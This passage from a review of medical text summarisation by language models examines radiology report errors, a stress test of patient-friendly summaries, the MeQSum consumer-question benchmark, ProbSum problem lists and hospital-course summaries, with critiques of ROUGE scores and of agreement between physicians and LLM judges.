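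Both radiologists confirmed the error in 99 of the 200. *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025) reports that at least one radiologist confirmed 38 of the 50 flagged left–right errors and 31 of the 50 flagged negation errors, in which a "no" is missing or out of place. If about half of the 606 flags were correct, roughly one report in 180 contained an error. The true rate is probably higher, because the search counted only errors that both models flagged.

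In *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 flagged contradictions between the findings and the impression, or within either section, in 80 of 638 reports (12.5%). It classified only six reports as having a critical problem of any kind. The flags come from a model, so some may be false alarms.

Models also make left–right errors. The thrombectomy summaries in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* contained hallucinations in 23% to 25% of cases, and 45% of these hallucinations named the wrong side. If each faulty summary contained one hallucination, about one summary in ten named the wrong side of the brain. The models were small, and newer ones may do better, but automatic checks can miss errors. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, researchers planted anatomical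 mislabelling that could lead a surgeon to the wrong site. Without special instructions, GPT-4.1 detected 49% of these errors in MRI reports.

### A stress test of summaries for patients

Under the 21st Century Cures Act, patients in the United States can read their own radiology reports, which radiologists write for other doctors. Language models can rewrite these reports in plain language. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (Paschali, Aali and colleagues, 2026) is a large test of such summaries. The models summarize the impression, not the findings. Because no reference summaries exist, the test deliberately changes the impression and checks whether the change appears in the summary.

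They took 13,801 reports from three collections: 5,125 abdominal CTs, 3,676 chest CTs and the 5,000 MRIs with the longest impressions. They then altered the impressions in two ways.

The first method was substitution. The program replaced terms with alternatives that change the meaning, such as "severe" for "mild" or "atelectasis" for "embolus", using a dictionary of 247 terms that a radiologist had checked. It could also change measurements, for example from 1.5 cm to 3.3 mm. It replaced one term, up to four terms or up to sixteen. The second method was removal. The program deleted the numbered point with the most medical terms, or up to three such points.

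The models summarised only 300 of the reports, 100 from each collection. With six models, two prompts and five levels of alteration, this gives 300 × 6 × 2 × 5 = 18,000 comparisons between a summary of the original and a summary of the altered version. GPT-5, acting as the judge, first listed each finding with its location, severity and certainty, then compared the summary of the altered impression with the other texts.

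The table shows the results after substitutions. The ranges cover the two prompts, a detailed one and a single sentence.

| Model | Kept all unaltered facts | Contained a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 85–86% | 28–30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70–76% | 35–36% |
| MedGemma | 67–71% | 41–42% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | under 50% | 61–66% |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | under 50% | 61–71% |

The sixth model, Llama 3.3, ranked between MedGemma and the two smallest models. GPT-5-mini's summaries fully reflected the substitutions in 39% to 40% of cases, partly reflected them in 42% to 43%, and did not reflect them at all in about 18%.

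GPT-5-mini missed 23.7% of the altered anatomical terms, 22.3% of the terms for certainty and 21.2% of the descriptors, such as "substantial", but only 8.1% of the altered diseases. It missed the word "suspicious" in 24 of 46 cases. A patient would thus usually learn the name of the disease but might not learn how bad or how certain it is. In one example, the program changed "mild" enlargement of lymph nodes to "marked", and Claude's summary mentioned only enlarged lymph nodes near the right lung.

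These miss rates may be somewhat too high. The judge listed the changes it noticed, and a program searched the list for the substituted terms, allowing only for variants such as plurals. If the judge described "marked" as "severe", the program could have counted a miss.

### Why these are not everyday error rates

A substitution can produce a report that no radiologist would write. If one sentence of an impression mentions an embolus and the next has atelectasis in its place, a model may try to reconcile the two, and the judge may count its explanation as a hallucination. The odds of a hallucination were 1.86 times as high with up to sixteen substitutions as with one. The preference for long MRI impressions also raised the rates, since the odds were less than half as high for the chest CTs as for the MRIs.

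Paschali and colleagues give no hallucination rate for summaries of unaltered reports, which would be the natural baseline. The closest figure is for reports with a point removed, because the remaining sentences are still the radiologist's own. GPT-5-mini's hallucination rate on those reports was 14% to 18%.

Two radiology residents rated 105 of GPT-5-mini's summaries, and the researchers classified the 100 hallucinations in them that at least two of three raters (the residents and GPT-5) had flagged. Of these, 45 were recommendations for follow-up that the report did not contain, 15 were added reasoning, 12 were added words about certainty and 11 were added details. Only two were invented diseases. An unsupported statement such as "your doctor may order another scan" can worry a patient, but it is less dangerous than a false report of a tumour.

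The residents' ratings also cast doubt on the headline rate. Of the 105 summaries, 66 (63%) were flagged by at least two of the three residents, about twice the 28% to 30% that GPT-5 found on the larger set. If GPT-5 also flagged about 30% of the smaller set, it must have passed more than 30 summaries that at least two residents flagged.

The researchers measured agreement with the macro-F1 score, which calculates an F1 for each possible rating and averages them. GPT-5's overall agreement with the residents was 0.55 and 0.56, compared with 0.53 between the residents. All three scores are close to the 0.5 expected by chance. If two raters each flag a share p of the summaries at random, the F1 is p for "flagged" and 1 − p for "not flagged", so the average is 0.5 whatever the value of p.

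For hallucinations, agreement was 0.52 between GPT-5 and each resident and 0.46 between the residents, about what random flagging would give. Agreement was clearly better than chance only on whether a summary reflected the alterations (0.59 to 0.61), a question with three possible ratings and a chance level of about 0.33. Paschali and colleagues avoided kappa, the usual measure that corrects for chance, because it is unstable when one rating is much more common than the others. They attribute the low agreement to the subjectivity of the task.

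As a result, the study can't show that GPT-5 identified the right summaries, and the 28% to 30% figure comes from one judge using one definition. The ranking of the models is also uncertain, because it changed with the judge. MedGemma ranked itself first, with GPT-5-mini close behind. It also ranked Qwen 3 among the best on factual accuracy, while GPT-5 had placed Qwen 3 near the bottom.

The rate was much lower on a simpler task. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), a model sorted real reports into a fixed template without having to shorten or translate them. Residents found unsupported content in 5 of 513 X-ray reports (1.0%) and 6 of 407 CT reports (1.5%).

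### AI-drafted impressions of real reports

GPT-4 had no advantage in conciseness on the Stanford study's radiology reports, and one of its published impressions is wordy. Later models are also wordy when given no examples. In *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026) compared three impressions for each of 200 CT reports from a Florida cancer centre. The radiologists' own impressions averaged 41 words. Those from a Rad AI model fine-tuned on two to five years of each radiologist's reports averaged 34, and those from GPT-4.1, which had detailed instructions but no examples, averaged 75.

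Including an example in the prompt can make generated impressions more concise. In *The current status of large language models in summarizing radiology report impressions* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), three clinicians rated impressions that language models wrote for Chinese reports. For CT reports, ERNIE Bot's conciseness rating rose from 2.46 out of 5 without an example to 4.49 with one. The clinicians still did not consider the models ready to replace radiologists.

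In the Florida study, the four radiologists who had written the reports, three other radiologists and three oncologists rated the impressions without knowing their source. Phadke and colleagues publish only average ratings on scales from 1 to 3, but error rates follow from the averages and standard deviations. If a share a of the impressions is one point below the top mark and a share b is two points below, then:

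average = 3 − a − 2b

variance = a + 4b − (a + 2b)²

Solving for a and b gives the approximate shares in the table. The same method, applied from the other end of the scale, gives the harm column.

| Impression | Below top mark for correctness (original radiologists) | Below top mark for correctness (other radiologists) | Harm above the lowest level (other radiologists) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's own | 14% | 18% | 11% |
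| Rad AI's model | 12% | 13% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13% | 9% | 12% |

The models were about as correct as the radiologists. Phadke and colleagues call the harm ratings uniformly low and find no significant difference between people and models in the radiologists' ratings. But their test of the extent of harm, using the other radiologists' ratings, favoured the original impressions over those of Rad AI's model (p = 0.03). Neither the correctness result nor the harm result is firm, because agreement between these radiologists was close to chance on both (Krippendorff's α of 0.03 to 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed well only on conciseness (0.67). Several of the researchers work for Rad AI, which sells the fine-tuned model.

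Both groups of radiologists clearly preferred the shorter impressions to GPT-4.1's. The oncologists had no significant preference and found GPT-4.1's impressions slightly clearer. Doctors who receive reports may therefore tolerate, or even welcome, detail that radiologists consider clutter.

In *Exploring the Role of AI in Enhancing Nuclear Medicine Report Impressions* (Khatami, Abbaspour-Raddakheli and colleagues, 2026), three specialists at a hospital in Ottawa rated 200 impressions for PET/CT scans, which show both the activity and the shape of tissue. ChatGPT-4o wrote 100 of the impressions and trainees wrote the other 100. The specialists judged 92% of the model's impressions correct, and 91% of the trainees'. They checked the impressions only against the written report, so they could not notice findings that the trainee had overlooked on the scan. A third of the comments on the model's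 impressions were complaints about length, compared with none of the comments on the trainees' impressions.

The study also reports that ChatGPT-4o used stronger words for certainty than the trainees did, with an average of 4.23 against 3.69 on a scale from 0 to 5. Impressions without any such word score 0, and these made up 19% of the trainees' impressions and 6% of the model's. Excluding them, the averages are 4.50 for the model and 4.56 for the trainees. The model therefore stated how certain a diagnosis was more often, as its prompt required, but its wording was no stronger when it did.

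These studies rated finished drafts, whereas in practice a radiologist would read the draft and decide. Wang and colleagues tested this with six radiologists, who diagnosed 500 brain MRI cases from the written findings, first alone and then, six weeks later, with DeepSeek-R1's suggestions and reasoning. The radiologists' accuracy rose from 74.6% to 90.6%, and their average reading time fell from 61 to 53 seconds. The suggestions led them to change their diagnosis correctly in 104 cases and wrongly in 24 (4.8% of all cases).

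## Patients' questions

Radiologists write for colleagues in a fairly fixed form, while patients' messages have no set form, and sometimes only the patient knows what a message meant. A summary can therefore stay close to the patient's wording and still misstate the question.

MeQSum, the dataset for this task, draws on a collection of messages to the US National Library of Medicine. *Semantic annotation of consumer health questions* (Kilicoglu, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2018) describes the collection, which contains 1,740 emails to the library's customer service and 874 questions typed into the search box of its health website, MedlinePlus. The researchers replaced names and places with placeholders but kept the original spelling and grammar.

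One email concerns a woman who coughs up blood. The writer mentions a doctor's visit in 2012, tests that found nothing, and a trip to Indonesia, where doctors diagnosed active tuberculosis. "TB" runs into the next word, and "contagious" appears as "contages". Kilicoglu and colleagues find three questions in the email: how to treat the disease, whether it is contagious, and how to get tested. A summary could cover these topics in 14 words:

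> How is active lung tuberculosis treated, is it contagious, and do housemates need tests?

The last part differs from the researchers' reading. The email reads "who is the pople staying with her need to do test", and the writer seems to be asking whether the housemates need a test, or which of them do. The difference matters, because housemates who don't realise they need a test won't look for a place to get one.

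### Two rules for the reference summaries

Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman (2019), in *On the Summarization of Consumer Health Questions*, selected 1,000 messages, and three medical experts condensed each into a short question. (The version that Van Veen and colleagues used has about 1,200.) The experts followed two rules:

- The question must lead to correct and complete answers to the original message.
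- It must be impossible to shorten the question further without breaking the first rule.

The rules suit a search program, which returns more wrong answers when a query contains side details, but a doctor replying to a patient may need those details. In the first section's example, the one-line question leaves out that the woman with dizzy spells is 81, which would affect the advice.

A medical doctor then checked every summary, scoring it 1 (perfect), 0.5 (acceptable) or 0 (incorrect), and replaced the incorrect ones. Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman report an "inter-annotator agreement" of 96.9% based on these scores. If this is the average score, the doctor considered at least 94% of the summaries perfect. But the figure doesn't show whether a second expert, given only the message, would have written the same question, which is much harder than approving a finished summary.

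### When the reference leaves out a question

Reference summaries average about 14 tokens, so they can't easily cover a long message in full. In one example, a stroke patient asks about NeuroAiD, a product advertised for recovery, and whether any treatment approved by the US Food and Drug Administration would help. The reference summary, "What are treatments for stroke paralysis, including neuroaid?", omits the word "approved", so a search based on it could return the kind of product the patient doubted.

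Another message is about pseudogout, a disease in which calcium crystals inflame the joints. The writer has read that treating certain other problems can make it less severe. The message asks what those problems are, how to treat them, and whether calcium supplements may be harmful. The reference is "what are the treatments for pseudogout?", which drops the calcium question and replaces the others with a more general one. Two of the models that Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman tested produced exactly this question, which gives a perfect ROUGE-L score of 1. The following summary keeps all three questions but scores only 0.21:

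> What conditions cause pseudogout, how are they treated, and are calcium supplements safe?

In a third message, someone with stage 3 kidney failure asks what to eat, whether drinking a lot of water helps, and whether there is a book about the disease. The reference summary is a question about where to find information and what the nutritional guidelines are. One model generated "kidney failure 3rd stage what foods do i eat?", which keeps the most practical question. Another generated "what are the treatments for kidney failure?", which the patient had not asked. The second summary has a higher ROUGE-L score (0.32, compared with 0.22 for the first) because "what are the" and "for" also occur in the reference.

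A higher average ROUGE score also did not always go with a better human rating. Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman rated 50 summaries from each of three versions of their model by hand. The version with the highest ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, scored 44.2 and earned 37% of the possible marks, while another version scored 42.8 on ROUGE-1 and earned 46%.

The best 2019 model reached a ROUGE-L of 42.8 on MeQSum, while GPT-4 reached 37.3 in the Stanford study. Physicians in that study nevertheless rated GPT-4's questions slightly better than the experts'. The test samples differed, and the scoring software may have too. The older model probably did not understand patients better, but it had trained on MeQSum's own summaries and could learn their stock phrases, such as "what are the treatments for".

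The 2019 study also classified its best-scoring model's errors. In 38% of them, the summary missed or misidentified the focus, the main thing the patient asks about. In 31%, it had the wrong type of question, such as one about treatments for Williams syndrome when the patient wanted to know where to get a genetic test. In 24%, the summary was incomplete or longer than necessary, and in 7%, the question made no sense for its subject.

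Yadav, Gupta and colleagues (2021) built a model that received extra guidance on the focus and type of each question. It beat the best earlier result on MeQSum by 10.2 ROUGE-L points. They also checked by hand whether the summaries were correct, which is necessary because a wrong question can easily score higher on ROUGE than a right one.

### Two ambiguous messages from the Stanford study

Van Veen and colleagues describe two cases in which, unlike in the errors above, the message is not clear enough to show what went wrong. In the first, a patient mentioned "diabetes and neuropathy". GPT-4 repeated the phrase, while the expert wrote "diabetic neuropathy", which means nerve damage caused by diabetes. Neuropathy is nerve damage of any cause, and it often produces numbness or burning in the feet.

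AIcrowd's *MEDIQA 2019*, the page of a competition on medical questions, defines one question as entailing another if every answer to the second is also a complete or partial answer to the first. The expert's summary passes this test only if every answer about diabetic neuropathy helps this patient. These answers would help if diabetes caused the nerve damage, which is likely, since diabetes is a very common cause. But metformin, a common diabetes drug, can lower vitamin B12, and a lack of B12 also damages nerves. A patient with a B12 deficiency would read about controlling blood sugar and might not ask for a B12 test, and the damage can become permanent if treatment starts late.

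GPT-4's wording doesn't specify a cause. If the patient does have diabetic neuropathy, a search using the literal question may return some general pages about diabetes that the patient doesn't need. Reading them takes a few minutes, so the literal summary is safer even though the expert's interpretation is probably correct.

In the second case, a patient asked about tests and their locations. GPT-4 restated this, and the expert inferred a broader question about tests and treatments. The literal version is better by MeQSum's rules, because the patient didn't ask about treatments. The expert's version also fails the entailment test, since an answer that covers only treatments doesn't answer the message. An undiagnosed patient might read about drugs for a disease that a test would have ruled out, and learn less about where to go. The expert may have guessed correctly what the patient wanted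 to know next, but a patient who finds the right clinic can ask about treatment there, so the literal reading again does little harm.

The entailment test does not detect omissions, because it accepts partial answers. "How is tuberculosis treated?" would pass as a summary of the email about the woman who coughs up blood, although it omits the risk to her housemates. MeQSum's first rule, which requires complete answers, would exclude that summary.

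The Stanford readers sometimes liked GPT-4's literal wording and sometimes did not, so a preference for one version doesn't show that the other misstated what the patient meant.

### How far physicians agree, task by task

Aali and colleagues had physicians grade model outputs on a four-step scale from no risk to high risk. Krippendorff's α compares the raters' rate of disagreement to the rate expected by chance. The last column of the table gives the best F1 score, averaged over the four grades, of any LLM judge (a language model that grades the same outputs). Random guessing would score about 0.24 on patients' questions.

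| Task | Physicians' agreement (α) | Outputs with one of the two middle grades | Best LLM judge (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's message to one question | 0.560 | 49% | 0.413 |
| Findings to impression | 0.861 | 41% | 0.635 |
| Impression to plain language | 0.872 | 45% | 0.605 |
| Conversation to note | 0.830 | 28% | 0.692 |
| Answer to a medication question | 0.904 | 33% | 0.695 |
| Hospital summary into Spanish | 0.943 | 21% | 0.552 |

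Physicians agreed least on patients' questions, and the judges also did worst on them. But each α is based on only 15 outputs, so Aali and colleagues advise caution. If three physicians grade each output and α treats all disagreements alike, a single dissenting grade lowers α by about 0.06, so about five such grades separate an α of 0.56 from one of 0.86.

The two middle grades may explain part of the low agreement. One counts as "acceptable" and the other as "potentially unsafe", and nearly half of the question summaries received one of them, the largest share of any task. Many of the outputs contained errors that the researchers had requested, so these shares don't measure how often models make mistakes.

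The Stanford study also measured agreement between readers, on a larger sample. For correctness, the intraclass correlation was 0.31 on patients' questions, 0.58 on radiology reports and 0.74 on progress notes. The same five hospitalists judged the questions and the progress notes, so a difference in expertise cannot explain the gap between those two. The figure for the questions is low partly because one hospitalist rated every pair equally correct. The hospitalists agreed more about the completeness of the questions, with a correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.45 for the completeness of radiology reports.

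LLM judges had a similar problem. GPT-4o scored 0.360 on patients' questions, and Aali and colleagues' extra training, which included MeQSum messages, raised this only to 0.361. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with 0.413. Most outputs were graded by only one physician, so a judge could lose points for a grade that another physician would have given. Across the six tasks, the trained GPT-4o tended to do better where physicians agreed more (a correlation of 0.67), but six tasks are too few to rule out chance. The Spanish translations were an exception, since physicians agreed most on them but the judges still did poorly.

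### Ambiguity or unclear rules?

Physicians may disagree because the messages are ambiguous, or because nobody has told them how much detail a one-line question needs. An example from Aali and colleagues points to the second explanation. A patient with MDS, a bone marrow disease, takes copper and receives the chemotherapy drug Vidaza, but has copper readings that are usually too low. The message asks where to get help. The model's summary was:

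> Where can I get help managing copper levels with MDS and current treatments?

The physician graded the summary low risk because it omitted Vidaza, while GPT-4o found no risk. Both grades are defensible, depending on whether "current treatments" is specific enough. Neither mentioned that the summary also omits whether the copper is too low or too high. The length limit didn't force either omission, as "Where can I get help for low copper with MDS while on Vidaza?" is also 13 words long.

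Clearer rules help people agree on simpler tasks. In *Qcorp*, agreement between annotators rose from 0.67 to 0.88 in one group and 0.92 in another after they discussed their differences and refined the rules. But in a similar project, *Classifying Chinese Questions Related to Health Care Posted by Consumers*, five people sorted 200 patients' questions by topic under a detailed scheme, and all five agreed on only 73.

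But a rule can make summaries agree without making them correct. If MeQSum's experts had agreed always to read "diabetes and neuropathy" as "diabetic neuropathy", their summaries would match but would still mislead a patient whose neuropathy came from a B12 deficiency. Rules can settle how much detail to keep, but neither rules nor models stronger than the 2024 and 2025 ones that Aali and colleagues tested can supply a fact that the message doesn't contain.

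### Several references, or a question back to the patient

When a patient's message is ambiguous, using a single reference question treats one expert's guess as the only correct answer. For example, if the reference is "How can I treat diabetic neuropathy?" and a model writes "How can I treat diabetes and neuropathy?", the model's ROUGE-L score is 0.77, even if the message supports both readings. If both questions were references and the higher score counted, the model would score 1.

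This makes the test fairer, but the narrower reading would also score 1, even for a patient whose neuropathy has another cause. Several references show which readings are reasonable, but not which one the patient meant. They also take more work, because at least two experts have to summarise each message independently. Their summaries would at least show how often experts read the same message differently, which the 96.9% figure does not.

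Researchers could also test whether a summary meets MeQSum's first rule by searching with it and checking whether the results answer the patient's message. This test would not need a reference summary, and it would have exposed the missing calcium question. A failed search would not necessarily mean that the summary was bad, though. Kilicoglu and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which knowing a message's topic and question types was enough to find authoritative answers in only 60% of cases.

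Only the patient can confirm what they meant. For the first Stanford message, a program could ask, "Has a doctor told you that diabetes caused your nerve damage?" Asking delays the answer, and some patients won't reply or won't know, so it is worth doing mainly when two readings lead to different advice and the wrong one could cause harm. For the tuberculosis email, a reply can cover both how to get a test and who needs one, without asking.

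MeQSum can't show whether such questions help, because its messages are years old and their writers can't reply. A hospital that summarises messages from its own patients could find out by asking them whether the short question is the one they meant.

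## Hospital notes, from one progress note to a whole stay

A patient's message is hard to summarise when its meaning is unclear, whereas hospital notes are hard because they often don't name the patient's problem. Doctors write them for colleagues who can work out the problem from a row of numbers.

In ProbSum, a model has to summarize an intensive-care progress note as a problem list. The note is about 1,000 tokens long and full of unlabelled numbers and abbreviations, and the list is about 23 tokens long. *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction* describes the four parts that a progress note usually has. The subjective part records what the patient reports, and the objective part holds vital signs, test results and examination findings. The assessment comes next, followed by the plan, which lists each problem with its treatment.

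ProbSum's annotators took the reference diagnoses from the plan section of each progress note. According to *Development of a Human Evaluation Framework and Correlation with Automated Metrics*, the model sees only the other three sections. It has to infer which problems the doctor went on to treat, so the task is closer to diagnosis than to shortening a text.

### Inferring a problem or inventing one

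The invented examples below show how gradually a correct inference turns into a hallucination.

| Line in the note | Entry in the problem list | Does the note support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Known HTN" | Hypertension | Yes, HTN is the usual abbreviation |
| "Creatinine 2.1, from 1.0 two days ago" | Acute kidney injury | Yes, by the usual definition |
| "Temp 38.6. Urinary catheter. White cells in urine, culture pending" | Urinary tract infection | Doctors could disagree |
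| "Eos 2%" | Eosinophilia | No, the value is normal |

Doctors usually diagnose acute kidney injury when creatinine reaches 1.5 times its earlier level within a week, so anyone can check the second entry with a calculator. The third entry needs judgement, because many patients with a catheter have white cells in their urine without an infection, and the fever may have another cause. Van Veen and colleagues define a hallucination as information that a reader cannot infer from the source text. Under that definition, one careful checker could count the urinary infection as a hallucination and another could accept it.

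The Stanford study's published examples include similar cases. In one, a reader wrongly blamed the model for a hallucinated urinary tract infection that the expert had put on the problem list without support in the note. A false entry like this can lead to unnecessary antibiotics and stop doctors from looking for the real cause of a fever. The expert may still have been right if the patient's doctors knew of a test result that the note leaves out, but we can't tell from the published example.

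GPT-4 also listed several wrong conditions, including eosinophilia, a raised number of the white blood cells that often increase with allergies. A doctor who believes it might suspect a drug allergy and stop a medicine the patient needs. Van Veen and colleagues do not explain the mistake, but GPT-4 may have misread a number. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), some models rewriting clinical notes mistook blood pressure values for breathing rates when the notes used shorthand.

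In another comparison, GPT-4 found low blood pressure and anaemia that the expert had missed, but left out the patient's history of high blood pressure. That history still matters when the pressure is too low, because doctors usually pause blood pressure tablets and someone has to remember to restart them. Old conditions are among the first to be left out when there is room for at most seven problems.

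### The 2023 competition

Eight teams submitted final systems to a 2023 competition based on ProbSum, according to Gao, Dligach and colleagues (2023) in *Overview of the Problem List Summarization (ProbSum) 2023 Shared Task*. The organisers scored the entries mainly by ROUGE-L. The test set on PhysioNet's *BioNLP Workshop 2023 Shared Task 1A* page has 237 newly annotated notes.

A Cambridge team won with a ROUGE-L of 32.77, as Manakul, Fathullah and colleagues (2023) report in *CUED at ProbSum 2023*. They used 765 notes to fine-tune several copies of Clinical-T5, a sequence-to-sequence model pretrained on medical text. Groups of these models generated candidate summaries together by combining their probabilities for each next token. The system then chose the candidate with the lowest expected error, in practice the one most similar to the others. This suits an overlap metric, but it could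 discard a rare problem that only one candidate included.

GPT-4 later scored 27.2 in the Stanford study, on different notes. The scores are weak evidence of which system was better, because ROUGE-L is a crude measure of problem lists. If the reference is "Pneumonia; acute kidney injury", the correct list "Pneumonia; AKI" scores 0.33, about the same as the winning average, while the wrong list "Pneumonia; acute liver injury" scores 0.75.

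Later work has moved further towards diagnosis. *Development of a Human Evaluation Framework* uses GPT-3.5 to list the three most likely diagnoses, both direct and indirect. *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs*, from 2025, adds a knowledge graph, a database of linked medical concepts, to help the model infer the disease from the findings.

### Summarising a whole stay

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary. One section, the brief hospital course, describes what happened between admission and discharge, and a doctor short of time may read only that section. Its writer has to draw on many documents and, according to *What's in a Summary?* (2021), link each problem to its symptoms, procedures and drugs and keep the events in order.

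*A Dataset and Benchmark for Hospital Course Summarization* (Aali, Van Veen and colleagues, 2024) made the task simpler. Its dataset, MIMIC-IV-BHC, comes from discharge summaries written at Beth Israel Deaconess between 2008 and 2019. A program extracted the hospital course from each summary as the reference, and the rest of the summary became the source text. This produced 270,033 pairs, averaging 2,267 tokens in the source and 564 in the reference.

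The source text therefore contains much of the answer. It includes the discharge diagnosis and the instructions for the patient, which often retell the stay in plain language. In the published example, a woman had a torn spleen after a colonoscopy, and her instructions begin by explaining why she was in intensive care. A doctor wrote these parts knowing how the stay had ended, so a hospital that wants a model to draft the hospital course from the daily notes would not have them yet.

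Aali and colleagues tested models on three groups of notes, sorted by length.

| Length of source text | Average tokens in source text | Average tokens in reference | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,024 tokens | 711 | 104 | 6.8 |
| 1,024 to 2,048 tokens | 1,471 | 148 | 9.9 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 tokens | 2,496 | 225 | 11.1 |

The longer notes also need stronger compression, so a lower score on them could come from either their length or the compression. Even in the group with the longest notes, the references are on average less than half as long as those in the whole dataset. Few notes can be longer than 4,096 tokens, given the average and the spread, so random selection within each group could not have produced such short references. The paper mentions only a minimum length for the hospital course, which would make the references longer. The tests therefore provide little evidence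 about long and complicated stays.

GPT-4, with one example in its prompt, scored about the same on all three groups. Llama2-13B, fine-tuned on 2,000 pairs from each group, did worse as the notes grew longer. Versions trained only on short notes did badly on long ones, while a version trained on all lengths did best on notes above 1,024 tokens. But for the two longer groups, Aali and colleagues report only BERTScore, which can barely change when a summary gets much worse, so GPT-4's steady score is weak evidence that it left out no more from the longer notes.

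### Why readers preferred GPT-4's hospital courses

On the short notes, Llama2-13B's automatic scores were slightly higher than GPT-4's. Five clinicians then rated 30 hospital courses from each model and the doctors' 30 originals from 1 to 5, without knowing who had written which. They clearly preferred GPT-4's for comprehensiveness, conciseness, factual correctness and fluency. All of GPT-4's ratings were 3 or higher, compared with 47% of Llama2-13B's and 40% of the doctors'.

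Surprisingly, 60% of the ratings for real hospital courses were below the middle of the scale. The removal of private information may be part of the reason. In the published example, the doctor's text begins "Ms was admitted to on" because the name, place and date are gone. Such gaps make a text less fluent and could show readers which version came from the hospital. Llama2-13B was trained on thousands of texts with the same gaps and may have learned to write that way. This would raise its overlap with the references and lower its ratings. GPT-4 saw only one example. The study doesn't test this explanation.

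The readers were also an odd panel for the task, since three of the five were radiologists and only one specialised in internal medicine. Their agreement was moderate (Krippendorff's α of 0.47).

All 30 notes came from the shortest group, with an average of 711 tokens, less than a single progress note in ProbSum. The reader study is good evidence that overlap metrics can miss a large difference in quality, but it can't show whether GPT-4 keeps its advantage when summarizing a long stay.

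The same doubt applies to larger comparisons that rely only on automatic scores. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for MIMIC-IV Clinical Note Summarization* ran 16 models on 30,000 notes averaging 1,602 words and found that larger models did not always score higher. One of its two prompts told the models to copy bullet-point lists word for word, a task that a small model can do well.

### Notes from several days

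A patient's full record can hold hundreds or thousands of notes, according to *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*. In *Zero-Shot Large Language Models for Long Clinical Text Summarization with Temporal Reasoning*, Kruse, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how giving a model more of the record affects its output. They used MIMIC-III patients aged 65 or over who had stayed in hospital for more than three days.

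In one task, open models wrote the assessment and plan for a given day. They received that day's data alone, with the previous day's progress note, or with all earlier progress notes. Each score below is the average of three overlap metrics, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Context length (tokens) | Day's data (about 3,100 tokens) | Plus previous note (about 5,400) | Plus all earlier notes (about 6,900) |
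|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7B) | 4,000 | 35.8 | 43.9 | 42.1 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 8,000 | 36.8 | 52.9 | 52.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 128,000 | 36.4 | 44.2 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (32B) | 128,000 | 37.9 | 44.9 | 44.5 |

One earlier note helped every model a great deal, and the rest of the history added almost nothing. Kruse and colleagues conclude that models struggle with longer histories, but copying may be a simpler explanation for part of the result. Doctors often copy yesterday's plan and change a few lines, so a model that does the same will score well against today's plan. Older notes would then add little to the score, even if they contained something the doctor needed to know. The study doesn't score yesterday's unchanged plan as a baseline, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from copying.

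In a second task, the models wrote the diagnoses, hospital course and discharge instructions. To avoid overloading them, the researchers supplied only the last 24 or 48 hours of the record, which averaged 500 and 1,940 tokens respectively. Notes from the last two days of a six-day stay may not describe an operation on the first day, so low scores on this task don't show how well models handle a long record.

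### Events in the wrong order

Kruse and colleagues also shuffled the measurements out of time order, and the scores improved slightly. They suggest that patients near discharge are stable, so the order matters less. The metrics may also be unable to detect any damage from shuffling, since they measure the words and concepts a summary shares with the reference and are barely affected by errors in timing.

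A doctor who read ten pairs of summaries did notice. This emergency physician found that the models kept listing diagnoses that appeared early in the record and that doctors later ruled out. They also presented less relevant diagnoses as the reason for admission and left out critical parts of the stay. Ten pairs and one reader are too few for an error rate, but the mistake is easy to picture. Suppose that these two lines come from different days:

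> Monday: Possible pulmonary embolism. Start heparin.
>
> Tuesday: CT shows no embolism. Stop heparin.

Every word of the summary "Pulmonary embolism, treated with heparin" comes from the record. A family doctor who believes it might keep the patient on blood thinners for months, with a risk of bleeding. The summary also contains a certainty error because it omits "possible", but restoring the word would not make it right, since the embolism had been ruled out by Tuesday.

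*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) reports a related error in models that reasoned step by step about patients' notes. An expert reviewer found cases where a model treated a past condition as current. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes* also lists confusion about time among the common errors.

Giving the model less text may help. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches the record for passages that seem relevant and passes only those to the model. In the tests by Kruse and colleagues, this raised Llama 3's average score on discharge summaries from 25.9 to 32.3 but lowered its average score on daily plans from 52.9 to 44.3. The physician found somewhat fewer hallucinations in Qwen's summaries with retrieval. But retrieval can also find one event and miss a related one. A search for "embolism" might return Monday's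 note and miss a Tuesday note that says only "CT negative, stop heparin".

The data agreements kept Kruse and colleagues from using proprietary models, and all the models they tested were small by current standards. Stronger models may follow a sequence of events better, but the study did not test any.

### Longer records and records that models wrote

In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (November 2026), Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci deliberately varied the length of patient records. They gave a model all the notes written before discharge for 300 hospital stays from MIMIC-III and had it write the hospital course. Then they padded the same records with extra text and compared the results. At the highest level of padding, the records doubled in length.

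Adding snippets or problem lists copied from earlier human notes, or standard template text, left the quality of the summaries about the same, but adding another model's summaries of the earlier notes lowered it. With the largest amount of added text, a language model acting as judge rated accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale for these model-written summaries than for copied snippets of equal length.

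The researchers also tested whether a model's writing style was the cause by having a model reword the copied notes without changing the content. The padding again did no harm, so the damage came from what the AI summaries contained. Liu and colleagues don't identify the mechanism. One possibility is that the second model follows the inserted summary in choosing what to include, and so repeats its omissions.

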